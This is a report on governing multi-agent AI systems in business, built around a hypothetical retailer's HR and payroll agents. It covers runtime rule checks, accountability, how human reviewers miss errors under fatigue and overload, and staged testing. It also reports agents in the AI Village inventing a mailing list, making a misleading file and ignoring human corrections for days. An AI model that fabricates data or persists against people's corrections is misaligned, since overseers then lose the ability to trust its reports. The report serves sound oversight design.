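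The written decision should fit on a page or two. The retailer might approve listed versions of the three agents for one season and up to 3,000 hires. The record would name the owner and set conditions: store managers confirm returning workers' roles within five working days, a payroll manager releases the money, and IT rehearses the shutdown before the first hire. Each condition needs a person and a date, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the retailer has met it. IMDA points out that some risk always remains after a company has applied its controls, so the record should also state which risks remain and who accepted them.

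Approval covers the system as reviewed, so the record has to define what would reopen the decision. IMDA suggests four kinds of trigger: technical changes such as a new model or tool, changes in the business, odd or worsening behaviour, and new legal requirements. It suggests a lighter review for small changes such as prompt refinements, and a full review for changes such as a new model or more autonomy. This ranking could lead the retailer to review a consequential change too lightly. Its HR agent keeps an old job code because of a single sentence in its instructions, and rewording that sentence could alter hundreds of logins and wages. Even for a small edit, the size of the review should depend on what other agents do with the result.

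Some systems change so gradually that no single change seems to need a review. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, call this "authority creep". A company starts with a cautious pilot, then relaxes the confirmation requirements little by little until the agent has the powers of a high-risk system but only the controls of a pilot. They quote an account from financial services: "no one made a bad decision; no one made the decision at all". They propose storing the limit on an agent's autonomy as a formal rule that only a higher authority can change. At the retailer, an engineer could then propose that the payroll agent release small payments by itself, but only the owner could allow it.

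### From a wage clause to a blocked payment

Software can't enforce a condition such as "pay returning staff correctly" until people make it more precise. Suppose the retailer's contract promises "the hourly rate for the employee's role". HR knows that a returning employee's role is settled when the store manager confirms it. Compliance decides what counts as proof, here a dated confirmation under the manager's login. IT can then write a rule that the payroll agent may not pay a returning worker unless it set her rate after the manager confirmed her role.

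The order matters, as the case of last winter's supervisor shows. She is returning as a till assistant.

| Step | What happens | May the payroll agent pay her? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The HR agent reopens her record, which still has the supervisor's job code | No, nobody has confirmed her role |
| 2 | The payroll agent sets a supervisor's rate from that code | No, for the same reason |
| 3 | The store manager confirms that she is a till assistant, and the HR agent corrects the code | No, the rate is older than the confirmation |
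| 4 | The payroll agent sets the rate again from the new code | Yes |

After step 3, her HR record looks correct because the job code is right and the "role unconfirmed" note is gone. A check that read only the record would therefore miss the wrong wage.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) proposes a general form for rules of this kind. It defines a rule as a function, π(A, P, s, Σ), that returns the probability that an agent's proposed action would break the rule. A is the agent, P is its path (the sequence of steps it has taken so far), s is the action it proposes to take next, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the company's agents.

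In the wage example, A is the payroll agent and s is a payment. P shows when the agent last set the worker's rate. Σ shows that the HR agent reopened an old record, and it shows when the manager confirmed the role. The function returns 1 if there is no confirmation or if the rate is older than the confirmation, and 0 otherwise. It can't be computed from the payroll agent's own path alone, because the confirmation went to the HR agent.

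Ordinary permissions are a simple version of the same function, one that considers only the agent and the type of action. They can forbid the payroll agent to make payments, but they can't allow or block a payment based on what happened earlier. Written instructions to the agent don't count as a rule in this sense, because they make a bad action less likely but don't prevent it. IMDA likewise advises companies to block a forbidden action in the system instead of telling the agent not to take it. Kaptein and colleagues also require that the same inputs always produce the same result, so that an auditor can later reproduce the decision. The check has to run before the action, because a review of the logs the next morning would find the wrong wage already paid.

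When several rules apply, the paper combines them into one score by multiplying the values of 1 − π and subtracting the product from 1. If one rule returns 0.2 and another 0.5, the score is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.6. The paper describes this score as the probability of breaking at least one rule, but that holds only if the violations are independent, and violations of two rules that rely on the same job code are not. The retailer can avoid this problem for payments by using only rules that return 0 or 1.

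Blocking a payment can also do harm. If a store manager forgets to confirm a role, the worker goes unpaid on payday, which breaks the contract in a different way. Kaptein and colleagues therefore let the system add a step instead of ending the task. The retailer could use this to send the case to a payroll manager, who sets the rate and pays by hand. In the policy language that Joshi and colleagues propose, a permission can carry a duty with a deadline. For example, IT could let the payroll agent hold back a payment provided it alerts the payroll manager within an hour.

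*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* is a conceptual paper without experiments, and two of its three authors are affiliated with the company Kyvvu. The method assumes that an agent can't get around the check, which may be false for agents that write and run their own code.

In IMDA's framework, Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, describes a related system for its own payroll. Before each monthly run, the HR director issues a digital authorisation that lists the employee records the agent may use, the contribution rates and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the authorisation and blocks anything outside it. This would stop a transfer far above the expected total, but it might not stop 300 till assistants from being paid supervisors' wages. If the retailer calculated the ceiling from the same job codes, the error would raise the ceiling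 too.

### When nobody knows who answers

Researchers at the Wharton School asked more than 1,000 business leaders, from managers and directors to owners and founders, who is responsible when an AI system makes a "consequential" error. According to Entrepreneur's *Who's at Fault When AI Makes a Serious Mistake?*, roughly a quarter of respondents named the employee who used the tool, and similar shares named that employee's manager and the risk team. About one in ten named the vendor, and a similar proportion did not know.

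These figures don't prove that companies are confused internally, because the respondents work for different companies, and a small firm with no risk team has to give a different answer from a bank. Two other surveys address this more directly. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI 'agent boss' is reshaping accountability* cites research by the software company Asana, which surveyed 2,025 office workers in the US and UK in 2025. A third had no idea whom to contact about a problem with AI. An earlier 2025 report from Wharton found that a third of enterprises had no individual role accountable for AI.

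One incident shows why all of the Wharton answers can seem reasonable. Leeron Walter, a vice president at Teramind, described a large US retailer where an employee used AI to automate emails to customers. Because of a mistake in the instructions, the system sent false refund and cancellation messages to more than 18,000 people in under six hours. The employee wrote the instructions, the manager was responsible for the employee's work, and a risk team might have asked why one person could email so many customers without a second check. Walter did not name the retailer, and her company sells employee-monitoring software, so the story is weak evidence of how common such mistakes are. But it shows that when no owner is named in advance, a company can make a case against almost anyone involved.

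### When every reviewer approves

A company can approve something harmful even when every required reviewer signs off. In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable behaviour by the company's chatbots. It allowed a chatbot to engage a child in romantic or sensual conversation. Reuters reported that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the examples of such conversations were erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, that the company had removed them, and that it should never have allowed such conversations with children.

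The public account does not establish whether the reviewers read and accepted those passages, or signed a long document after checking only the parts that concerned their own department. If they missed the passages, each reviewer should record which pages they examined, and one person should read the whole document. If they read and accepted them, more signatures from the same management would not have helped, and the company needed a reviewer independent enough to refuse. Stone's reply also reflects badly on the approval process, because the reviewers should have compared the standards with Meta's existing policies.

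Separate checks can also fail even when no reviewer misses anything in their own area. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues show this with a simulation of lending that has 200 automated credit components and two groups of applicants who are equally likely to repay. One group has short credit histories ("thin files"), so the components' estimates for that group are less certain. Each component lowers an applicant's score according to how uncertain its estimate is.

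Suppose two applicants both have an estimated creditworthiness of 0.5, and a component subtracts 0.3 times the uncertainty from each estimate. In the simulation, the uncertainty is 0.30 for ordinary files and 0.65 for thin ones. The applicant with the ordinary file scores 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.41, and the applicant with the thin file scores 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.305. A lender that approves everyone above 0.35 accepts the first and rejects the second.

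The local check tests only whether a component treats two applicants with the same score in the same way. Every component passed it every time. Meanwhile, the components all adjusted their caution in response to the same signal about losses, and the gap in approval rates between the groups grew from 5 to 41 percentage points. The study's limit was 5 points. With an added monitor that compared approval rates across the whole population and restricted the components that contributed most to the gap, it stayed at about 5.2 points.

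All of this evidence comes from a simulation in which the researchers chose the groups, the uncertainty and the limit, and gave the monitor direct access to the true difference, which a real bank would have to estimate. The paper states that the results do not show how large the effect would be in actual lending. The example also depends less on having many components than the paper's title suggests, because a single component with the same penalty would also favour people with ordinary files. The check was too narrow to detect the unfairness, and 200 passes made the system look safer than it was.

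The retailer would make the same mistake if it only checked logins and wages against the job code, because both checks would pass for all 300 former supervisors. At least one check has to compare the final result with something outside the chain, such as the store managers' own list of who does which job.

### Why it is hard to trace an outcome

Suppose the retailer overpays one of those workers and asks who caused it. The HR agent kept the old code, the payroll agent used it, the store manager was late in confirming the role, and an engineer had linked the two agents. If any one of these had been absent, the overpayment would probably not have happened, so the usual test of a cause, whether the harm would have occurred without it, points to all four. Investigators cannot simply run the agents again, because the same agent may take different steps on the same task.

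Even in theory, it is hard to check that a process of successive decisions has no responsibility gaps, which are outcomes for which no individual agent is responsible. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues cite a mathematical result that this check is "Π₃-complete". Roughly, this means that a general method has to settle questions of the form "for every choice here, is there a choice there, such that for every further choice…", and the number of combinations soon becomes too large to search. They conclude that companies should assign answerable roles in advance instead of trying to prove that no gap exists.

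Records make the task easier if they cover people's decisions as well as the agents' actions. For each action, Kaptein and colleagues would store the agent's identity, its path, the action it proposed, the shared record at that moment, the score, and whether the system allowed the action. Joshi and colleagues add the rule that applied and a hash of all the rules. The hash is a short code calculated from the rules' text, and it shows whether anyone has changed them since. They acknowledge that their prototype's log is not tamper-proof and that it stores the names of data fields but not their contents. Leaving out the contents would be a serious omission for the retailer, because an investigator could see that the payroll agent had read a job code but not which one.

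An investigator can't tell from a log of actions why the retailer linked the agents. That requires the dated decision, its conditions, the name of the owner at the time, and a map of which agents pass information to which others. If part of the chain runs on a supplier's system, some of these records belong to the supplier, so its contract has to guarantee access to them. Reid and colleagues make the related point that control is complete only where one organisation governs every agent.

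Naming an owner settles who must answer for an outcome, but not who caused it. This creates a risk for the owner, because the company may find it convenient to blame them for faults that came from a budget cut or a supplier. Accounting Today's *Who is ultimately responsible for an organization's AI* describes research in which people judged morally serious mistakes made by teams with unclear responsibility. They assigned more responsibility to a person who worked with an AI system than to one who worked with another human. The owner therefore needs the power to delay a release and stop the agents, and a written record of each time a superior overrules the owner.

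### One decision-maker or a committee

Supporters of a single decision-maker argue that each member of a committee can assume somebody else has checked. One person says in IBM's *AI decision-making* that "shared accountability often leads to no accountability". One person can also decide faster, and staff know whom to call. The Meta case fits this argument, since several departments approved the document with the passages still in it.

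A committee can bring knowledge and independence that a single employee lacks. As the stale job codes showed, no one employee at the retailer knows enough to judge all three agents. The person who wants the agents is also badly placed to judge them. A head of staffing who has to fill 3,000 jobs in a month will be tempted to dismiss a missing confirmation as a detail. Banks have long dealt with this problem by separating roles. De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues recommend that the business side be responsible for the agents and their results, that a separate risk function challenge the business side, and that internal audit check both.

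A company can partly reconcile the two positions by sharing the review but leaving the decision to one owner. Each department can block a release on grounds within its own field, such as an unlawful use of data or a shutdown that IT has not rehearsed. The owner makes the decision once the objections are resolved and answers for it afterwards. If the owner and a department can't agree, a named executive decides and records the reasons. Each department still has an incentive to object, because people tend to notice a bad release more than a useful one that never happened. There is little evidence on which arrangement leads to fewer incidents. The case for each rests mostly on professional advice and companies' accounts of their own methods, and IMDA specifically invited examples of responsible deployment.

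Business teams often complain that this review delays useful work, and the complaint is partly justified. Kaptein and colleagues account for it in their mathematics by trying to maximise the useful work that agents complete while keeping expected violations below a fixed limit. If the only goal were to limit violations, a system could meet it by blocking everything.

The retailer can roughly calculate when a review is worth the time. If five people spend four hours each examining the linked agents, the review takes 20 hours. If correcting one wrong wage takes 15 minutes, correcting 300 takes 75 hours. In staff time alone, the review is worthwhile only if it has at least a 27% chance of preventing the fault. That may be realistic for three new agents that handle wages, but clearly not for a tool that summarises meetings. This is why reviews have tiers. If a company sends every request through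 the full process, its staff will learn to avoid it.

In October 2025, Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) released two coding agents before it had finished every control. It limited them to its own employees and lower-risk systems, and did not allow connections to external tools. Meanwhile, it built central logging and a safer way to make those connections, and it has since begun extending access to other agencies. GovTech also found that frequent approval requests tired the people who had to answer them, and that the approved route to external tools required complicated software on each developer's computer. It now lets users run some commands in a closed-off environment without asking each time, and it has simplified the route to external tools.

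## What human reviewers can and cannot catch

Most plans for controlling agents rely on a person to catch what the software misses, so tired reviewers, like those GovTech found, are a problem. Whether reviewers catch these errors depends on when the case reaches them, what they see on screen and how much time they have.

### Before, during and after an action

When an action requires prior approval, the software pauses the agent until a person agrees. Only this kind of human oversight can prevent irreversible harm, such as a payment to a fraudster's account, but it also delays every correct request.

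With monitoring, the agent keeps working while a person watches and steps in if something looks wrong. The person usually can't stop the first wrong action but can prevent later ones. If outdated job codes are about to produce 300 wrong supervisor logins, somebody who notices the tenth can still stop the other 290. But it is hard to stay alert through hours when nothing goes wrong, and the safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 test-car crash failed to do so.

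An audit examines the agent's work after it is done. Auditors can correct mistakes, find their cause and protect the next batch of cases. They also have more time than an approver to compare the results with the store managers' own lists.

An audit can still prevent harm that comes some time after the action. If the payroll agent sets the wrong rate for a returning worker in the first week of the month, an audit in the third week would stop the wrong payment, because wages are paid at the end of the month. But a worker who is given a supervisor's login can approve refunds that same day, so the retailer needs someone to approve these logins in advance.

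### How much review one person can do

The retailer's three agents perform 375 actions an hour. If the retailer sends a fifth of them for approval, reviewers receive 75 requests an hour. A careful reviewer has to open the contract, read the HR record and look for the store manager's confirmation, which might take six minutes. Each hour of the agents' work therefore creates 75 × 6 = 450 minutes of review, enough to occupy 7.5 people full time. Over the month, reviewers would receive 12,000 requests, which would take 1,200 hours to check. If the retailer assigns only one reviewer, she has 48 seconds per case, with no breaks.

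Oversight saturation happens when agents act faster than reviewers can check their actions. For example, if a retailer's agents send 75 requests an hour and its five reviewers can handle 50 between them, the queue will grow by 25 an hour and reach 200 by the end of an eight-hour day. The retailer could slow the agents down or add reviewers, but a manager has to decide to do either. If nobody does, the reviewers will probably clear the queue by checking each request less closely. Reid and colleagues warn that saturation can begin long before a failure gets through, so a month without incidents doesn't prove that the review works.

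### Why reviewers approve the wrong thing

Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated output more than the evidence warrants. A reviewer who has seen the payroll agent set 500 correct rates may stop working out the next rate herself, which leaves her with nothing to compare the agent's answer with.

Reviewers can also miss a fault because it isn't visible in the request. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks permission to send it. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file. The retailer has the same problem with a request to create a supervisor's login for someone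 whose record contains a supervisor's job code.

The researchers tested this with 80 unpaid volunteers, split equally among four versions of an approval screen. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
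| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would lead to | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information, and the benefit of arranging it better is less certain. After statistical adjustment, the best screen reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95% interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests on each of the two screens. The stale job code is probably this kind of fault, because it passes from an old record through one agent to another.

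Even on the two best screens, these volunteers approved between a quarter and a third of the unsafe requests. The retailer's single reviewer would have slightly more time per case than they took, but she would have to review cases all day, while their sessions lasted about 20 minutes.

Long sessions matter because reviewers get tired. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes "approval fatigue", meaning that people who click "approve" many times stop paying close attention. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company later measured this with 1,053 paid testers, who believed they were taking part in a coding study. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect.

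Only 143 of the 1,053 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of this decline may reflect differences between testers, since those who click quickly may reach their fiftieth request sooner. Auto mode, an automated check that uses a classifier to block risky actions, stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands. Testers caught only six that it missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

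Anthropic ran the study to support a change to its own product, and the testers were not risking their own code. The commands were also obviously dangerous, which makes them well suited to an automated check. A supervisor's login looks valid, so software, like a person, would need the missing note about the unconfirmed role to catch the problem.

People can do much better under other conditions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Judging by Yan's figures, participants who approved each action separately blocked about 60% of the overreach, at least as much as those who relied on an automated reviewer. They had few requests to review, and more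 than a third of those requests were overreach, whereas Anthropic's testers were looking for one bad command in a long series. The retailer's reviewers would have a task more like that of Anthropic's testers, so they would probably block less than 60%.

Loss of skill takes longer to appear, and none of these experiments could detect it. The best-known evidence comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), who studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in the patients or the workload may explain part of the drop. A payroll clerk who only approves rates could similarly lose the skill she would need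 most when the agent was wrong.

### How people's habits change as they use agents

Anthropic has also studied how people supervise Claude Code in ordinary use. A summary of its February 2026 study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, reports that new users let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's repost of the study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

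These users seem to be replacing approval with monitoring, which may be reasonable for a programmer who can watch the work and restore an earlier version of the code. The figures don't show whether their interruptions came in time to prevent harm. Claude Code asked for approval of each action by default at the time, so some people may have changed a setting they never liked. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it, leaving a more trusting group of experienced users.

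By August 2026, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission requests. Most of these requests were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval as a whole. They may have rejected many of them for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the proposed design, but the difference still suggests that people engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones. The retailer could therefore ask a store manager to confirm one list of 40 returning workers and their jobs, instead of sending her 40 separate requests.

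Anthropic also reports that 62% of users had either told the agent to stop asking about operating system commands or used a mode that skips permission checks. A quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people watch an agent depends on the apparent risk, their trust in the agent, how much time they have and how tired they are. A written policy that requires approval of every action is therefore weak evidence of how much review takes place.

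### What happened when a software company produced more than it could review

The clearest evidence from inside a company concerns computer code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can examine before it is added to the main version.

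The company reached the target after ten months. The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer, which the researchers counted as substantive review, fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

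The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed capacity for careful review. Approving without comment doesn't always mean that a reviewer failed to read the code, since a good change may need no comment.

Quality did not obviously fall when people reviewed less code. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat or declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. The earlier human reviews may have caught few serious faults, or automated review may have caught them instead. The damage may also take longer to appear, and the researchers had no data on outages, hidden defects or how hard the code will be to maintain. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they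 can't rule out harm. Because the study covers one company with unusually generous AI budgets, it is better evidence that human review can decrease than of what happens to quality afterwards.

The retailer can't assume its own results would stay flat. Programmers can run automated tests on a change and reverse it later, but a wrong wage is harder to detect and recover. The company measured success by completed pull requests, which didn't show that people were reviewing less. The retailer would also miss a drop in reviewing if it counted only new hires processed per day.

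### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider may build them into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice when it behaves abnormally, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For some systems that identify people from biometric data, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

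Article 14 will apply on the same delayed timetable as the other high-risk rules. The retailer's agents probably won't fall under it, but the five abilities are still a useful test. The 48-second reviewer's employer could train her in all five and give her a stop button, and she would still lack the time to read the contract. The article doesn't set a minimum time per case or a share of errors that overseers must catch, although a regulator could argue that oversight isn't "effective" if nobody has time for it. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, because a reviewer who knows about the habit still needs enough information to resist it.

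### Whether required oversight makes flawed systems look safe

The legal and technology scholar Ben Green makes a more basic objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, for example by reviewing their recommendations or making the final decision. He argues that research gives little reason to think people can do this well, because they often defer to bad advice, override good advice and fail to improve the combined result.

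Green concludes from this that the oversight policies can do harm. A government can defend an unreliable or unfair algorithm more easily if it promises that a person will check it, because the public wrongly believes that the person can correct its faults. When something goes wrong, the blame tends to fall on the official who reviewed the case instead of the leaders who chose the system. Green would require the agency to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to democratic review before adoption.

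Defenders of human oversight can reply that Green's evidence is mostly about predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which a reviewer cannot check. The retailer's reviewer can phone the store manager and ask what job the worker has. Reviewers can check many agent actions this way, so they may do better with agents than with risk scores, provided they have the time.

Another reply is that good oversight depends on design. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, reviewers approved 55% of unsafe requests with the worst screen and 24% with the best. This weakens the claim that people can't do the job, but a control that misses nearly a quarter of unsafe requests still can't justify an otherwise unacceptable system. Johann Laux, in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), accepts that overseers are fallible and argues that institutions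 should be designed to allow for their failures, much as democracies limit and check the people who hold power.

Green's argument is strongest against companies that treat a reviewer's existence as proof of safety. It does not imply that they should remove the reviewer and change nothing else. Anthropic used its testers' poor performance as a reason to make auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans in August 2026. That may well be an improvement for coding, but by Green's standard the automated check also needs independent evidence that it works. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

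### Remedies, and the evidence for each

Reid and colleagues propose several ways to keep human oversight from becoming a formality, but they report no measurements of how well these remedies work. The evidence from other sources is uneven.

The company limits how many cases a reviewer may handle in a given time at each level of risk. It tracks how long cases have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each one, and how often they object. If the load exceeds the limit, the system must slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. At six minutes per case, the retailer's limit would be ten cases an hour.

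Nobody seems to have published a test of such a limit on people who review AI agents. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers suggests that shorter sessions could help, and the software company's case shows what can happen without a limit. But more time alone isn't enough. In the approval-screen experiment, the volunteers who read the log took longest and still approved more unsafe requests than those who used the better-arranged screen.

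**Routing by risk.** The retailer's risk tiers already route cases this way, requiring approval only to reopen a returning worker's record or grant a supervisor's access. If 1,000 of the 3,000 hires are returning and 100 are supervisors, reviewers receive 1,100 requests in the month, or about seven an hour. At six minutes each, these take roughly 41 minutes of every hour, so one person can do work that previously needed 7.5 people.

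Researchers have measured versions of this remedy, with mixed results. In Yan's experiment, one group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. Each rule could allow the action, forbid it, or make the agent ask each time. The rules reduced the average number of approval requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but the group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed every action. The time saved was also uncertain once Yan counted the time spent writing the rules.

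The rules failed mainly because people avoided making them firm. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and a person approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went through. A company has an advantage because HR and IT can set firm rules together instead of leaving each user to decide. But this is also riskier, since one bad rule then applies to every case.

**Planted errors.** A company can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by secretly adding cases it knows are wrong. The retailer might insert a fictional returning worker with a supervisor's job code and a note that her role is unconfirmed. The company must set up the software so that approving the case has no real effect, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. For real past cases, Reid and colleagues suggest that experts first establish the right answers without time pressure. The company can then compare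 those answers with the decisions reviewers make under their normal workload.

A small test measures reviewers' detection rate only very roughly. If they catch 15 of 20 planted errors, the rate is 75%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 91%. With 120 planted errors, one for every hundred of the original 12,000 requests, the margin shrinks to about eight points either way. That is enough to judge the team as a whole, but with eight reviewers, each would see only 15 of the errors, too few to rank individuals fairly.

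Anthropic's experiment shows that planted errors can reveal weak review, but not that regular tests make reviewers more careful. A test also covers only the faults that somebody thought to plant. If no one at the retailer had considered returning staff, the fictional cases wouldn't include them.

A reviewer who can only approve or reject one case at a time can do little about a fault that affects hundreds of cases. Reid and colleagues say reviewers should be able to stop an agent, pause the whole workflow, withdraw an agent's access to its tools and undo actions that are not yet final.

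This authority can make even weak review useful when the same fault keeps recurring. If reviewers have only a 13.6% chance of catching each wrong login, independently of the others, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.864²⁰) of catching at least one of the first 20. At a 5% detection rate, reaching the same chance takes 59 wrong logins. In either case, most of the 300 errors are still to come. But the first catch helps prevent them only if the reviewer pauses the agents and asks how many other workers have old job codes, rather than correcting the one record and moving on.

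The calculation also assumes that reviewers' chances of catching each case are independent. If their screen doesn't show the notes field, they will miss all 300. None of the studies above measured whether giving reviewers this authority reduces harm. Experienced Claude Code users interrupt their agents more often, but they are supervising their own work and don't have to explain a delay to a head of staffing who is short of till assistants.

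**Cases kept for people.** Reid and colleagues recommend leaving some decisions to people so that they stay engaged and keep their skills. The retailer's payroll clerks could set the rates for one new hire in 20, or 150 over the month, which would take 37.5 hours at 15 minutes each. The colonoscopy study gives reason to worry about lost skill, but it didn't test whether regular practice without AI prevents the loss. Nobody knows whether one case in 20 would be enough.

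This work could also expose mistakes if the payroll agent set the same 150 rates and the clerks could not see its answers. Any difference would mean that either the clerk or the agent was wrong. The clerks would need to start from the signed contract and the store manager's list instead of the HR record.

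## How systems of several agents are tested in stages

Planted errors cover only known faults. A company has to run its agents together on realistic work to find other faults before they affect staff.

### Failures that appear only between agents

Misunderstandings when one agent hands work to another are among the most common failures between agents. Reid and colleagues (2026) cite research in which poor coordination between agents caused roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems. Some agents withheld information that another agent needed, some failed to ask about an unclear request, and others acted in ways that didn't match their stated reasoning. The figure is a share of failures rather than of tasks, so a company can't use it to predict how often its agents will fail.

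Free text is easy to misread. When the retailer's HR agent reports that a record is "ready", it may mean only that the identity documents are on file, but the payroll agent may treat the role as settled too. Reid and colleagues recommend replacing free text with a fixed set of named fields that software can check. If the field "role confirmed by" is empty, the software can hold the record back until a store manager fills it in. Fields can still mislead, though. HR might use "start date" for the first day of the contract and IT for the first shift, and a software check would accept either date.

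Errors also pass down a chain of agents, because each agent tends to accept what it receives. The same study describes an experiment by Barrak in which one agent planned a task, a second carried it out and a third criticised the result. A flawed plan was the strongest single predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. For the retailer, this suggests adding checks to the HR record first, since the other two agents start from it.

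A company might check an agent's work by having a second agent repeat it and comparing the answers, but this misses errors when both agents make the same mistake. According to Reid and colleagues, Kim and colleagues evaluated more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. At that rate, a comparison would miss about 60% of the cases in which both agents are wrong. Developers also train models to be agreeable, and agents that can read each other's answers tend to move towards the apparent majority. Hiding the answers until every agent has replied reduces this effect, and using different models makes shared mistakes less likely.

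Agents that share files and memory can also drift away from their task by building on each other's mistakes. One example comes from the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies each have their own computer and share a group chat. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how four of these agents tried in 2025 to organise an event for 100 people to celebrate a story they had written. o3, an OpenAI model, invented a 93-person mailing list and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet then created an empty file whose name suggested an export of 93 contacts.

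All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, although several people told them repeatedly that it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the help desk. Meanwhile, Gemini 2.5 Pro emailed a real picture for the story to the other agents, who ignored it. AI Digest, which runs the experiment, has not worked out why some information stays in the group's memory and some disappears.

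AI Digest reports that the search ended when the agents gave up and recognised that the list had never existed, but Reid and colleagues write that a person stepped in after each agent had lost more than eight hours. AI Digest ran the experiment, so its account probably deserves more weight. Either way, the search continued for days despite warnings from people. The retailer's agents would process 150 new hires in eight working hours.

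The four agents used models from three companies, so mixing models did not prevent the failure. The empty file was a major cause, because the agents treated it as evidence that the list was real. Reid and colleagues suggest labelling each shared file with its creator and the evidence behind it. The retailer could label job codes the same way, so that a code marked "copied from last winter" would be harder to mistake for one that a store manager has confirmed.

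### Four stages of testing

In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend staged testing, which starts with simulation and moves through a sandbox and a pilot to a monitored release. Each stage exposes more people to harm, so the company can find many faults while they are still easy to reverse. They advise testers to compare each stage's results with those of the stage before and investigate any discrepancy before going on. The retailer still has to decide who runs each stage and what counts as passing, perhaps like this:

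| Stage | What is real | What is simulated | Who runs it | What they record | What allows the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The language models and draft instructions | A simplified version of the company | Engineers, with an HR clerk | Messages and choices in each scenario | The engineers can explain each failure and have fixed or blocked it |
| Sandbox | The agents, links and controls planned for release | Staff, tills, payroll and bank | Testers who did not build the agents | Every action, message and final record | No wrong login or wage in 300 typical hires; deliberate faults stay contained |
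| Pilot | 100 hires, with their logins and wages | Nothing, but people check every result | The accountable owner, with HR and payroll | Every correction a person makes | No new kind of fault by the first payday; an error rate close to the sandbox's |
| Monitored release | All 3,000 hires | Nothing | The accountable owner, with IT watching | Samples, complaints and unusual volumes | No further stage; a major change sends the system back to the sandbox |

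The accountable owner, who is under pressure to fill the jobs, should not run the sandbox alone.

### Trying out behaviour in a simulation

In a simulation, real agents act in a model of their working environment over many steps. The test needs many steps because an agent's behaviour depends on what has already happened, including earlier messages from other agents. Separate questions would miss an error that appears only after the fifth handoff.

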